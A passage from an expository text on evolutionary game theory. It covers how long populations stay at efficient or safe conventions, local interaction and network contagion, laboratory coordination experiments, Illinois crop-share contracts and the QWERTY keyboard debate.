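Two populations can spend the same share of their time in each convention yet switch between conventions at very different rates, so Kandori, Mailath and Rob also calculated how long each stay lasts. With the payoffs of the dormitory example, 20 players who err 10% of the time take on average about 420 periods to leave the worse convention and about five billion to leave the better one.

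The better convention is also the safe one in that example. In the running game it is not, and the stays are longer at the worse convention. Suppose ten players all revise in every period and err 10% of the time. Leaving all-B takes at least seven mistakes in the same period, which has probability

$$\sum_{j=7}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{10-j}\approx 0.0000091.$$

The average stay is 1 divided by this probability, or about 110,000 periods. Leaving all-A takes only four mistakes. The probability of that is 1.28%, so the average stay there is about 78 periods. If a period is a day, the players keep the efficient convention for about eleven weeks on average and the inefficient one for about 300 years.

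Both stays grow quickly with the size of the population.

| Players | Mistakes to leave all-A | Average stay at all-A (periods) | Mistakes to leave all-B | Average stay at all-B (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 8 | 2,400 | 13 | 255 million |
| 50 | 20 | 42 million | 31 | 2.3 billion billion |

The number of mistakes needed to leave a convention grows roughly in proportion to the population, so adding ten players multiplies the time spent at all-A by 25 to 30 and the time spent at all-B by more than 2,000. Fifty people who revise their choices daily would keep the efficient convention, all-A, for about 116,000 years on average, even though the long-run prediction is all-B.

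When mistakes are rarer, the long-run prediction is sharper but takes longer to come true. If ten players make mistakes 1% of the time instead of 10%, the average time they stay at all-A rises from 78 periods to about 500,000.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history determines the convention when people in a large population meet at random. If people deal only with a few neighbours, he found, mistakes can matter within a reasonable time.

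### Neighbours on a ring

In Ellison's model, people are arranged in a circle and respond to what their nearest neighbours are doing. Suppose each person plays the game from the running example with one neighbour on either side. Someone with one A neighbour and one B neighbour earns a total of 8 by playing A and 10 by playing B, so a single B neighbour is enough to make B the better reply.

Now suppose everyone plays A, people revise one at a time in random order, and one person plays B by mistake. If that person revises before either neighbour does, they go back to A. But it is twice as likely that a neighbour revises first and switches to B. Each of the two B players then has a B neighbour, so neither has a reason to switch back, and the A players on either side of them have a reason to switch to B. The block of B players grows until it meets another block.

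Blocks like this start at the same rate per person in a small town as in a large country. If people err 1% of the time, about half of any large ring plays B after each person has revised ten times, and about 90% after 19 times. If 1,000 people met at random instead, they would need about 400 mistakes at once to leave all-A.

The efficient convention cannot spread this way. The A player at each end of a block of A players has a B neighbour and therefore prefers B, so the block shrinks.

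*Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) describes how Ellison proved the general result. He considered one small neighbourhood and assumed the worst case, in which nobody outside it ever plays the safe action. Even then, everyone inside will very probably be playing the safe action after some fixed number of periods. This happens in every neighbourhood at once, and contact between neighbourhoods can only speed it up.

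With k neighbours on each side, k adjacent mistakes are enough to start the spread of the safe action. Weidenholzer explains that, as mistakes become rare, the expected wait for the safe convention is at most of the order of 1/ε^k, where ε is the probability of a mistake. This wait depends on the number of neighbours, not the size of the population. Leaving the safe convention takes mistakes by at least one person in every k + 1, so it becomes harder as the population grows.

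This difference also weakens the objection of Bergin and Lipman. In the earlier example, ten people who err with probability ε at all-B and only ε² at all-A end up at the efficient convention if they meet at random. On a ring with one neighbour on each side, leaving all-A takes one mistake, which is as rare as two mistakes at all-B. Leaving all-B takes at least five mistakes, so the safe convention prevails again. Weidenholzer credits the general argument to In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Akos Valentinyi, who showed that when an action can spread from a small group, the pattern of mistakes matters little in a large enough population.

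With more than two actions, a ring may lead to a different, possibly better, convention than random meetings. In Young's game, where conventions 1, 2 and 3 have payoffs of 6, 7 and 8, random meetings favour convention 2. On a ring with one neighbour on each side, a single person playing action 2 can convert a population at convention 1, and a single person playing action 3 can convert a population at convention 2. No single mistake can dislodge convention 3, so people end up with a payoff of 8.

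### Which networks let a convention spread

A ring is a special case. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) examines which networks allow an action to spread from a finite group to an infinite population by best replies alone. Each network has a contagion threshold, and an action can spread this way only if the share of neighbours it needs is no higher than that threshold. In the running game, the share needed for B is 40%.

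| Each person's neighbours | Contagion threshold | Can B spread from a finite group? |
|---|---|---|
| One on each side, on a line | 50% | Yes |
| The four nearest, on a grid | 25% | No |
| The eight surrounding, on a grid | 37.5% | No |
| The 24 within two steps, on a grid | 41.7% | Yes |
| One superior and two subordinates | 33.3% | No |

Morris proved that no network has a threshold above 50%, so A, which needs 60%, can never spread like this. If people adopt an action only when more than half of their neighbours have, each new adopter has more links to earlier adopters than to other people. Each adoption therefore reduces the number of links between adopters and the rest. A finite starting group has finitely many such links, so the spread has to stop.

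Close-knit groups can also stop B from spreading. Suppose people live in villages of three along a road, and each person deals with both fellow villagers and with one person in each of the two neighbouring villages. If two adjacent villages play A and everyone else plays B, each person in the two villages has three A neighbours out of four, which is more than the 60% needed to sustain A. If nobody makes mistakes, the two conventions can coexist forever.

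B may still spread on a network with a low threshold if a few B players are scattered across it at the start. On a grid where people have four neighbours, a square of B players cannot grow by itself, because each person next to one of its sides has only one B neighbour. But a stray B player beside the square gives the next person along that side a second B neighbour, and B can then spread along the whole side. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that the safe action would always spread from such a start, even though the contagion threshold of this grid is only 25%.

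Mistakes can also bring about fast change when groups have no contact with each other. According to Morris, Young showed in 1998 that it is enough for everyone to belong to some small, close-knit group. For example, if a million people play the running game in separate groups of ten and err 10% of the time, each group leaves all-A after 78 periods on average, so half of the groups have left after about 54. If the same million people met at random, they would in practice never leave all-A.

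In 2010, Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi compared waiting times on different networks for people who follow logit choice. As Kreindler and Young report, local clusters shorten the wait, while networks that are well connected overall tend to be slow. When most links are local and a few are distant, adding more distant links slows the change. Distant links speed up the spread of a disease, because one infected contact can be enough to pass it on. But a person in the running game needs more than 40% of their contacts to play B, and distant contacts mostly still play A. Montanari and Saberi let mistakes become vanishingly rare, however, so the waits are extremely long even on their faster networks.

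A population on a partly connected network can leave the wrong convention quickly if people make mistakes at a fixed rate. In a model by Ellison and colleagues, people on a circle respond to their two neighbours and two people drawn at random from the whole population. In the running game, someone would choose B if at least two of those four play B. Without mistakes, a block of B players shrinks, because those at its ends usually see only one other B player. But if people err more than 6.5% of the time, most of the population soon plays B, regardless of the population's size. With an error rate of 10%, B's share quickly exceeds 85%.

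On random networks, a population may fail to reach either convention. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* examines a game like the stag hunt in which people differ in how many of their neighbours must cooperate before they will. Full cooperation is stochastically stable under a wide range of conditions. But there can also be a huge number of equilibria with little or partial cooperation, and this number grows exponentially with the size of the population. The population can get trapped in one of these equilibria if people make few mistakes or if their choices depend heavily on past experience.

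### How much noise makes the change fast

Kreindler and Young showed that the change can be fast even if everyone meets everyone else, but this depends on how people make mistakes. Suppose people know the true shares and err 10% of the time, regardless of how much payoff a mistake would lose them. If a large population starts with everyone playing A, about 10% will play B in each period. B becomes the better reply only when 40% play it, so the population stays with A until far more people than usual happen to err at once.

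Under logit choice, the first mistakes make further ones more likely, because the loss from playing B shrinks as more people play it. The share of B players therefore rises for a while. It may settle at a low level or keep rising until most people play B.

A critical level of noise separates these cases. In the running game, it corresponds to an error rate of about 6% when everyone plays A. Below that rate, the expected wait grows exponentially with population size. Above it, the wait has an upper limit that does not depend on population size. With an initial error rate of 7%, half of a large population plays B after about 15 revisions per person. With 10%, this takes about seven.

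The critical level is lower when B is safer. In Kreindler and Young's rescaled version of the running game, the payoff from matching on B is 50% higher than the payoff from matching on A. If the initial error rate is above about 12%, the change is fast however small this advantage is. At an error rate of 5%, the change is fast only if the advantage is more than about 74%. For error rates of about 5%, Kreindler and Young estimate a typical wait of 20 to 50 revisions per person, which is similar to the wait when people interact locally. Lasting differences in taste have the same effect as noise, so the change can be fast even if nobody makes a mistake.

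Ellison and colleagues give general conditions for this kind of fast convergence. A population converges fast to a set of states if, as the population grows, the expected wait to reach the set stays below a fixed limit and the chance of leaving it within any given time shrinks to zero.

A population reaches a set of states quickly if some measure of its distance from the set falls on average by at least a fixed amount per period. For example, if the share of B players rises on average by at least two percentage points per period whenever it is below 50%, a population that starts with everyone playing A will take about 25 periods or less, on average, to reach 50%. A similar condition ensures that the population leaves the set slowly.

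On a ring, the share of B players can fall even when more than half of the people form a single block of B players, because the block gains users only at its two ends, while people anywhere inside it may play A by mistake. But the number of people for whom B is the better reply still rises on average, so Ellison and colleagues combine this number with the share of B players into one measure that improves until most people have B as their better reply.

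### Losing a good convention quickly

When the efficient convention is also the safe one, local interaction and noise help people escape a bad convention. Suppose matching on A in the running game gives each player 12 instead of 8. On a ring with one neighbour on each side, a small block of A players then spreads as B players did before. If everyone meets everyone else and follows logit choice, an error rate of about 7% when everyone plays B is enough to bring a large population close to everyone playing A, where people earn 12 instead of the 6 they get from matching on B.

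With the original payoffs, the same conditions destroy the efficient convention, A. Neighbours on a ring abandon it after a few dozen revisions each, while people who meet at random in a large population may keep it indefinitely. More noise does not help a population return to A once it is lost. When half the population plays A, B is still the better reply, so under logit choice more than half of those who revise choose B, whatever the noise. The share of A players therefore does not tend to rise past one half.

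*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) found this difference in an experiment with a three-player game. People in fixed groups quickly reached the efficient convention, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the safe one.

An organisation that divides its members into small teams to break a bad habit may also make a good habit easier to lose, if the good habit is risky for anyone who follows it alone. Small samples carry the same danger because they can also lead people quickly to the safe convention. Free movement between groups is different because it lets people get away from B players without giving up A.

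### Shared shocks and the speed of learning

Waits are longest when people make mistakes independently. A million people will almost never make the same mistake by coincidence, but they may do so because of a common cause. If an event that led half of an all-A population to play B happened once every 1,000 periods on average, the efficient convention would last about 1,000 periods at most, regardless of the population's size.

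Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, studied how long it takes people to get close to any equilibrium at all and stay near one most of the time, in a broad class of games that includes coordination games. If each person's decision to switch strategies depends on separate random shocks, this time can grow exponentially with the population, even in a three-player game with only eight strategies in total. If the shocks are sufficiently correlated, the time stays bounded. For example, a breakdown in communication might temporarily stop a whole group from learning about other strategies. This slows the group's responses, but it can still shorten the time to equilibrium because other people can move first, which breaks a pattern in which everyone keeps reacting to everyone else.

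People may also be uncertain about the payoffs themselves and learn about them over time. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) studies a risky action whose payoff depends on an unknown fundamental, such as the strength of a bank, and on how many people took the action in the previous period. Everyone receives private information about the fundamental. The safe convention prevails from every starting point if and only if people learn slowly enough.

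Whether learning is slow or fast depends on how quickly precision grows, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of a person's beliefs about the fundamental. Learning is slow if precision grows more slowly than the square of time. For example, precision grows only in proportion to time if people receive one equally informative signal per period. Learning is fast if people meet in random pairs and share everything they know, because each meeting can double their precision.

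When learning is slow, enough people remain mistaken about the fundamental to start a change towards the safe convention, and each period's choices give others a reason to follow. When learning is fast, mistaken beliefs disappear before the change builds up, so where the population starts can still affect where it ends up. In a version of the running game, a population that started at all-A could keep the efficient convention if its members learned quickly, but would lose it if they learned slowly.

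Koh and colleagues find that when learning is slow but people's information is precise, nearly everyone may keep the original action for a long time and then switch almost at once. When the information is noisy, the population changes gradually.

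## Laboratory groups that get stuck and groups that do not

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs, choose the size of the group and decide what its members see, and then watch which convention forms. Many experiments use a game from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each member of a group chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and the group's result depends on whoever chooses least. Someone whose own effort is e, in a group whose lowest effort is m, earns

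$$60+20m-10e.$$

Everyone earns 130 if all choose 7 and 70 if all choose 1. A person who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10.

In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) summarise experiments in which groups of 14 to 16 soon fell to the lowest effort, while pairs often reached the highest. Many later experiments repeated this pattern, although even pairs can fail if they keep changing partners or if effort costs more.

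The payoffs explain much of the difference, as they did for the teams of workers earlier. Suppose people consider only efforts of 1 and 7. The table shows how likely each of the others must be, independently, to choose 7 for 7 to be the better reply.

| People in the group | Required chance that each other person chooses 7 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 24 | 97% |

In a pair, neither effort level is safer than the other, so the success of pairs does not show that people can overcome a conflict between efficiency and safety. If each unit of effort cost 12 instead of 10, the threshold for a pair would be 60%, as in the running game.

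Riedl and colleagues ran the same game for 30 rounds with groups of eight and groups of 24. In the groups of eight, 64% of people began with an effort of 7. At that rate, if people choose independently, the chance that all seven of someone's partners choose 7 is only about 4%. By round 19, the lowest effort was the most common choice. Four of the eight groups ended up near an effort of 1, one kept its minimum at 3, and three coordinated on 7 during rounds 13 to 24. In one group, a single person began reducing their effort in round 25, and all but two of the others followed.

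All three groups of 24 did badly. In every round, at least one person chose 1, and from round 13 at least 90% of people chose 1 or 2.

These results support the view that learning favours the safe convention, at least in large groups with fixed members. But the groups got there by starting with a mixture of efforts, which most people then adjusted downwards, and not through rare mistakes that upset an established convention.

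### Why one low effort spreads

Copying successful players makes matters worse in this game. If one person in a group at 7 drops to 6, that person's payoff falls from 130 to 120, but everyone else's falls to 110. The person who dropped now earns the most, so anyone who copies the highest earner will lower their effort too. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, found that the outcomes closely match predictions based on Maynard Smith's test of stability, which compares what newcomers and incumbents earn.

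Imitation of this kind can never raise a group's minimum, because whoever chose the minimum always earned the most. Best replies can raise it, but only if the person with the lowest effort responds before the others do. The three successful groups of eight are unlikely to have been at 7 from the first round, so some members probably kept their effort high at a loss until the others caught up. None of the short-sighted learning rules in the earlier sections allows for such patience.

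### Groups that stay where they began

In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991), payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. The median in the last round was the same as in the first, so groups neither fell to the lowest choice nor rose to the best outcome.

A median is much harder to move than a minimum. If nine people all choose 7, one of them can lower the minimum, but it takes five to lower the median. Someone who deviates alone from the median mostly hurts themselves, so the others have no reason to follow.

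Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the subjects were uncertain only about what the others would choose. Ignorance of the rules therefore does not explain why these groups stayed at inefficient outcomes.

The median games fit the view that a group's history determines where it ends up, but they do not prove it. Cautious people may start low and stay low because they are cautious, whatever happened in the first round. To separate the two explanations, experimenters have to change a group's history. Roberto Weber did this in 2006 by starting with small groups and slowly adding members. According to Riedl and colleagues, groups that grew to as many as nine people reliably kept their effort above the minimum, though rarely at the maximum. About a third of the groups that grew to 12 occasionally reached full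 efficiency. A good start in a small group can therefore help as the group grows, but it does not guarantee success.

### Equal thresholds, different results

If people in a population choose best replies between two actions, their behavior should depend only on the share of A players needed to make A the better choice. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested this idea using data from eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects in total. None of the experiments let subjects talk before playing or kept the same pairs together throughout.

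One of the eight, by Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John van Huyck (2001), compared three games in which A was the better reply only above 80%. Groups of eight people met in random pairs for 75 rounds. Relative to the gain from moving everyone from B to A, choosing the wrong action cost 22 times as much in the third game as in the first. In the pooled data, 71% of people chose A in round 8 of the first game, 55% in the second and 31% in the third. (The figure for the first game includes a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.)

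Larger losses may teach people more quickly which action is currently the better reply. But *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* suggests another explanation. Its experiments also kept the threshold at 80%, and separately changed the loss from a wrong choice and how widely each action's payoffs varied. Raising the loss alone had no effect, but people chose B much more often when its payoffs varied less relative to A's.

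Every rule based only on differences in expected payoff, including logit choice, has trouble explaining this result. If two games have the same threshold and the same loss from a wrong choice, they can differ only by a constant added to every payoff and by a bonus for meeting an A player, which a player gets whichever action they chose. Neither changes the difference in expected payoff between the actions. The bonus of 10 in the first section was an example. In the experiment, cutting this kind of bonus pushed people towards B. They seem to care how good the efficient convention is, even when that should not affect their best reply.

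### How well safety predicts behaviour

Across the pooled experiments, people chose A more often when its basin of attraction was larger. By round 8, a basin ten percentage points larger was associated with an increase of about 18 percentage points in the share of people choosing A. In both games where A was safe as well as efficient, most people chose it. Where A was efficient but not safe, the share choosing it ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions.

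In the running game, the efficient action's basin is 40% of the population. None of the pooled games had a basin for that action between a third and a half, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment. Seventy people, divided into four sessions, played 16 games at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Partners earned 90 points each if both played A and 60 each if both played B, while the payoffs for a mismatch differed between games. The table shows eight of the games.

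| Share of A players above which A pays more | Chose A in round 1 | Chose A in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 24% | 84% | 97% |

The game with a 62% threshold is the closest to the running example. Fewer than half the subjects chose A at the start, and only a fifth chose it in the last round, as we would expect if subjects played best replies.

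Two other rows fit less well. With a threshold of 47%, A was already the better reply to the average behaviour in round 1, yet its share fell. With a threshold of 80%, half the subjects still chose A at the end, although B then earned more. In that game, A paid 90 against an A player and 40 against a B player, while B paid 85 and 60. A wrong choice therefore lost little, and subjects earned more against an A player whichever option they chose.

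Individual sessions varied even more than these averages. In the game with a threshold of 43%, more than 90% of people in one session came to choose A, while in another fewer than 20% did. A was both efficient and safe in this game, but that did not guarantee that most people in a group would choose it.

Behaviour also depended on whether people played one game or all 16 together. Another 68 people, who played only the game with the 62% threshold, chose A more often from the start, and its share then rose to a high level. Their higher starting share may have put some groups above the threshold. People who played all 16 games together were more likely to begin with A in a game if neighbouring games on the screen favoured it. Complexity alone does not seem to explain the difference, because people who played a single game with five actions behaved much like those who played one with two.

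Dal Bó and colleagues also tested whether risk aversion leads people to choose B. They paid 70 subjects in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money, so that anyone trying to maximize their chance of winning should act as if risk-neutral. By the last round, these subjects' choices did not differ significantly from those of people paid in money. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain these results, though models in which attitudes to risk determine the convention may still be right about people with extreme attitudes.

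### Testing the sampling rules

Experiments on coordination rarely show which rule people use, because several rules can lead to the same convention. Games with only a mixed equilibrium are more useful for this, since play never settles on a convention and each rule predicts different long-run frequencies. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, ran 12 such games with 108 groups of eight people. Each group played 200 rounds, with four people in each role and random pairing between roles.

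The study compared Nash equilibrium with action sampling, payoff sampling, an equilibrium based on logit choice, and impulse balance, which assumes that people drift towards whatever would have paid more last time. Action sampling fitted best with a sample of seven, and payoff sampling with six trials of each action.

The original ranking of the five theories contained errors. Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree corrected them in a comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst while the other four did about equally well. In a reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but argued that both sampling rules still did better than the logit-based theory over all the games.

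If people in the running game had the same sample sizes, the efficient convention would be hard to reach. When people reply to the whole population, A takes over only if more than 60% start with it. That threshold rises to about 74% with seven observations and about 66% with six trials of each action.

But nobody has established that people have a fixed sample size. Selten and colleagues report that the best-fitting size for action sampling ranged from one to 12 across data sets, and the best number of payoff trials from one to six. These ranges are wide enough to change the prediction for the running game completely, since samples of one, two and three all lead to different outcomes. Selten and colleagues question how much researchers learn about behaviour when the estimates vary so widely even in such simple games.

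The two sampling rules require different information, so experiments that vary what people know could help distinguish them. The evidence on how information affects outcomes is mixed. According to Riedl and colleagues, an experiment by Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart linked more specific feedback to more efficient outcomes, but the result does not seem robust.

Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, looked at how subjects changed their choices in a stag hunt. Subjects did not simply give best replies to what they had just seen. Computer simulations had suggested that groups would reach the efficient convention more often on a network with many tight clusters than on a random one, but the human groups did not. The simulations matched the laboratory results when the simulated players used the subjects' actual rule, so the learning rule can matter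 more than the network.

### Rings and grids

*Conventions and local interaction structures* (2002), by Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Claudia Keser, extended the previous section's experiment on circles and closed groups. People on a circle again reached the efficient convention less often than people in closed groups. Changing the number of neighbours on the circle had no lasting effect, which fits the theory that the safe action can spread through neighbourhoods of any size.

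People on a grid did even worse than people on a circle with the same number of neighbours. Morris's thresholds would suggest the opposite, but they apply when nearly everyone starts at A. Laboratory groups usually start with a mix of A and B, which makes it easier for B to spread across a grid. Results on circles also vary. Some groups whose members play with their neighbours do not settle on the safe convention, and others settle no faster than groups whose members meet at random.

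### Choosing whom to play with

The clearest cases of groups settling on the efficient convention come from experiments in which people choose their partners. In the minimum-effort experiment by Riedl and colleagues, people in some groups chose in each round how much effort to make and whom to interact with. Two people interacted only if both agreed. Each person's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their partners and was proportional to the number of partners.

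Nine of the ten groups of eight raised their minimum to 7 within ten rounds. In groups of 24, at least 98.6% of people chose 7 from round 9 until the last round, when some reduced their effort. By then, nearly everyone was interacting with everyone else, so the groups had not succeeded by splitting into smaller ones. Groups of eight earned a combined 913 points per round on average, out of a possible 1,040, compared with 630 when partners were fixed.

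The improvement came from excluding people who made little effort. In groups of eight, when a partner made less effort than a player and less than all of the player's other partners, the player refused to interact with that partner in the next round in 38.5% of cases. When the partner made at least as much effort as the player, the player refused in only 0.6% of cases. About 72% of those excluded for the lowest effort then raised it, and most kept offering to interact with the person who had refused them.

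When someone dropped a partner, their own payoff for that round fell in just over half of cases. Someone who cared only about the next payoff would often have kept the partner and reduced their own effort instead.

*Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version of the paper, adds that choosing partners improves results even when exclusion does not materially affect the person excluded. So exclusion cannot work only by punishing people. It also lets the others keep their effort high without depending on someone who may choose 1.

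*Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2021) found a similar effect with two actions. Groups of six played for 30 rounds, and each person used one action with all their partners. Two A players earned 95 each and two B players earned 75 each. When the actions differed, the A player earned 5 and the B player 90. A is the better reply only if more than about 93% of partners choose it, so with fixed partners a person should choose A only if they expect all five others to do so, a much stricter requirement than in the running game.

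| Outcome for a pair, all rounds | Fixed partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 33% | 72% |
| Both chose B | 54% | 12% |
| Mismatch | 13% | 9% |
| No meeting | – | 7% |

In the first round, both people chose A in 33% of pairs with fixed partners and 41% of pairs with chosen partners, which was not a significant difference. Later, mismatched pairs were mostly replaced by pairs in which both chose B when partners were fixed, and by pairs in which both chose A when people could choose their partners.

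A players excluded a current partner 23% of the time when that partner had just chosen B, and almost never when the partner had chosen A. They offered to meet a person they had not met in the previous round 72% of the time if that person had chosen A, and 15% of the time if that person had chosen B. B players rarely excluded anyone.

These experiments support the view that free choice of partners favours efficiency, but they do not support the assumption in many of the models that people reason short-sightedly. In the stag-hunt experiment, every meeting paid something and a refusal paid nothing, so someone who thought only about the current round would never refuse. For the minimum-effort game, Riedl and colleagues proved that best replies with rare mistakes lead in the long run to the lowest effort, with or without a choice of partners. The groups that could choose partners instead reached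 high effort within ten rounds, apparently because their members gave up some payoff now to influence what others did later.

### Thirty rounds and the long run

An experiment can show where a group goes from its starting point, but it will rarely show which convention is stochastically stable. Suppose eight people play a game with an 80% threshold, as in Battalio's experiment, and they all see what everyone else does, revise in every round and err 10% of the time. Two mistakes in a round are enough to upset the efficient convention, all-A, so it lasts about five rounds on average. Upsetting all-B takes seven mistakes, so it lasts about 1.4 million rounds. In a session of 75 rounds, the efficient convention would almost certainly collapse and not recover. If people erred 1% of the time, all-A would last about 370 rounds on average, and most sessions would show neither a collapse nor a recovery.

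A group's convention after 30 rounds is therefore not evidence for or against Kandori, Mailath and Rob's theorem. Experiments can more directly test the assumptions behind the long-run results, such as how people respond to one another and how often they deviate.

Most laboratory groups are also small enough for one person to influence the rest. In the pooled data on games with an 80% threshold, Dal Bó and colleagues found more efficient play where the same two people expected to meet more often. Someone who will soon meet the same partner again has a reason to choose A at a loss now, while in a large population of strangers most of the benefit would go to other people. Results from small groups may therefore make the efficient convention look easier to reach than it is in the populations the theory describes.

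## Conventions outside the laboratory

Experimenters know each convention's payoffs because they set them. Someone studying a real population usually sees only one of the conventions. If the population in the running game had settled on B, an observer would see people earning 6 and perhaps an occasional A player earning nothing. A would look like a poor choice because nobody would be earning the 8 that each person gets when everyone plays A. It is therefore much easier to show that people follow a convention than to show that another would be better for them.

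### Crop shares in Illinois

The landlords and tenants in Young's model have real counterparts in Illinois, where many landowners take a share of the crop instead of a fixed rent. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2001) used a 1995 survey to study how the two sides divide the crop. A contract can give the tenant any share, and the share can differ from crop to crop. Yet more than 90% of the 935 share contracts gave the tenant either half or two thirds of the corn, and almost all applied the same share to every crop.

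| Tenant's share | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

Northern tenants get half the crop on good and poor soil alike, and most southern tenants get more than that on soil of the same quality. The land is better in the north, so tenants there can make a living from a smaller share. But if landlords fitted the terms to each farm, shares would also vary within each region, because the best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst.

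Young and Burke considered several other explanations. Southern tenants might get more because they could earn more elsewhere, but average wages are lower in the south. Landlords might adjust other terms instead of the share, but those terms hardly vary either. Better tenants might choose better land, but output per acre doesn't rise with soil quality any faster than it does on test plots farmed in a standard way. Half is also the most common share in West Bengal, and it would be a coincidence if market forces led to the same figure in both places.

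In Young and Burke's own model, landlords care about their income and about offering the same contract as their neighbours. Young and Burke illustrate the model with an invented state where good soil yields 85, medium soil 70 and poor soil 60, and a tenant must earn at least 32. The north has good and medium soil, and the south has medium and poor. With shares in steps of 10%, landlords who cared only about income would offer tenants 40% on good soil, 50% on medium and 60% on poor.

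In a simulation where landlords value each matching neighbour at 3, most northern tenants get 50% and most southern tenants get 60%. A landlord with good soil loses 8.5 by offering 50% instead of 40%, but matching all eight neighbours is worth 24. Stronger pressure to conform doesn't merge the two customs. Tenants on poor soil need 60%, so a single custom would have to give everyone at least that much. Every northern landlord would lose 7 or more by switching to 60%, and only those near the boundary would match more of their neighbours.

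The survey identified farms only by county, so Young and Burke could not check whether landlords copy their neighbours. The data fit a local convention but do not show how people learned it.

They also don't show that the convention is inefficient. In the invented state, a farm's output is the same under every contract, so custom affects only how it is divided. A companion paper by Burke and Young, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2000), finds that tenants' net income rises sharply with soil quality, because they keep the same share of a larger crop. Landlords on good soil might do better with different terms, but their tenants would do worse.

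### The keyboard dispute

The best-known claim that a population is stuck with an inefficient convention concerns the QWERTY keyboard. According to David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to this layout while trying to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned at most about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines with no typebars to jam soon appeared. Some used the Ideal layout, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

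David argues that touch typing, which typists first learned on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s, made QWERTY the standard layout. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars therefore began to offer QWERTY as well.

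David uses an urn to explain how a small lead could become permanent. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, drawing red raises the chance of red next time from 50% to 67%. Once it holds 50 of each, drawing red raises the chance to only about 50.5%, so early draws matter most. In the version David applies to keyboards, where a colour's advantage keeps growing as it becomes more common, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%. The effect of early draws on the urn is permanent, unlike the effect of early history on the population in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model.

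David's evidence that the industry chose the wrong layout came from a later rival, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout reportedly repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in the magazine Reason, describes their search for the Navy report. In the report, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75% faster, while 18 given further training on QWERTY became only 28% faster. But the report measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY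 group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a mid-1950s government study by Earle Strong. Ten typists practiced on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong advised the government not to switch to Dvorak.

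A better keyboard layout may not be worth switching to. If Dvorak typists were 5% faster than QWERTY typists, someone who spent 100 hours retraining would need about 2,000 hours of typing, or a year of full-time work, to recover the time. Many experienced typists would reasonably decline, although everyone who learned the faster layout from the start would gain.

A better test would randomly assign many beginners to QWERTY or Dvorak, teach both groups equally well and follow them for years. Typing speed doesn't depend on how many other people use a layout, so an experiment could measure most of what people would gain if Dvorak were the convention, even though hardly anyone uses it now. In *Comparing Children's Typing Skills Using the Dvorak and QWERTY Keyboards*, Joyce and Moxley (1989) studied only four beginners, aged five and six, and none became a proficient touch typist.

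Even a large trial of this kind would not settle David's historical claim, because manufacturers adopted QWERTY decades before Dvorak's layout existed. The choice in the 1890s was between QWERTY and layouts such as the Ideal. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that typists using rival machines also set speed records in the late 1880s, so QWERTY faced real competition. However, the results of speed contests depend on the typists as well as the keyboards. David gives a plausible account of how an early lead became a standard, but nobody has shown that the standard makes typists much slower.

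### Sweden changes sides

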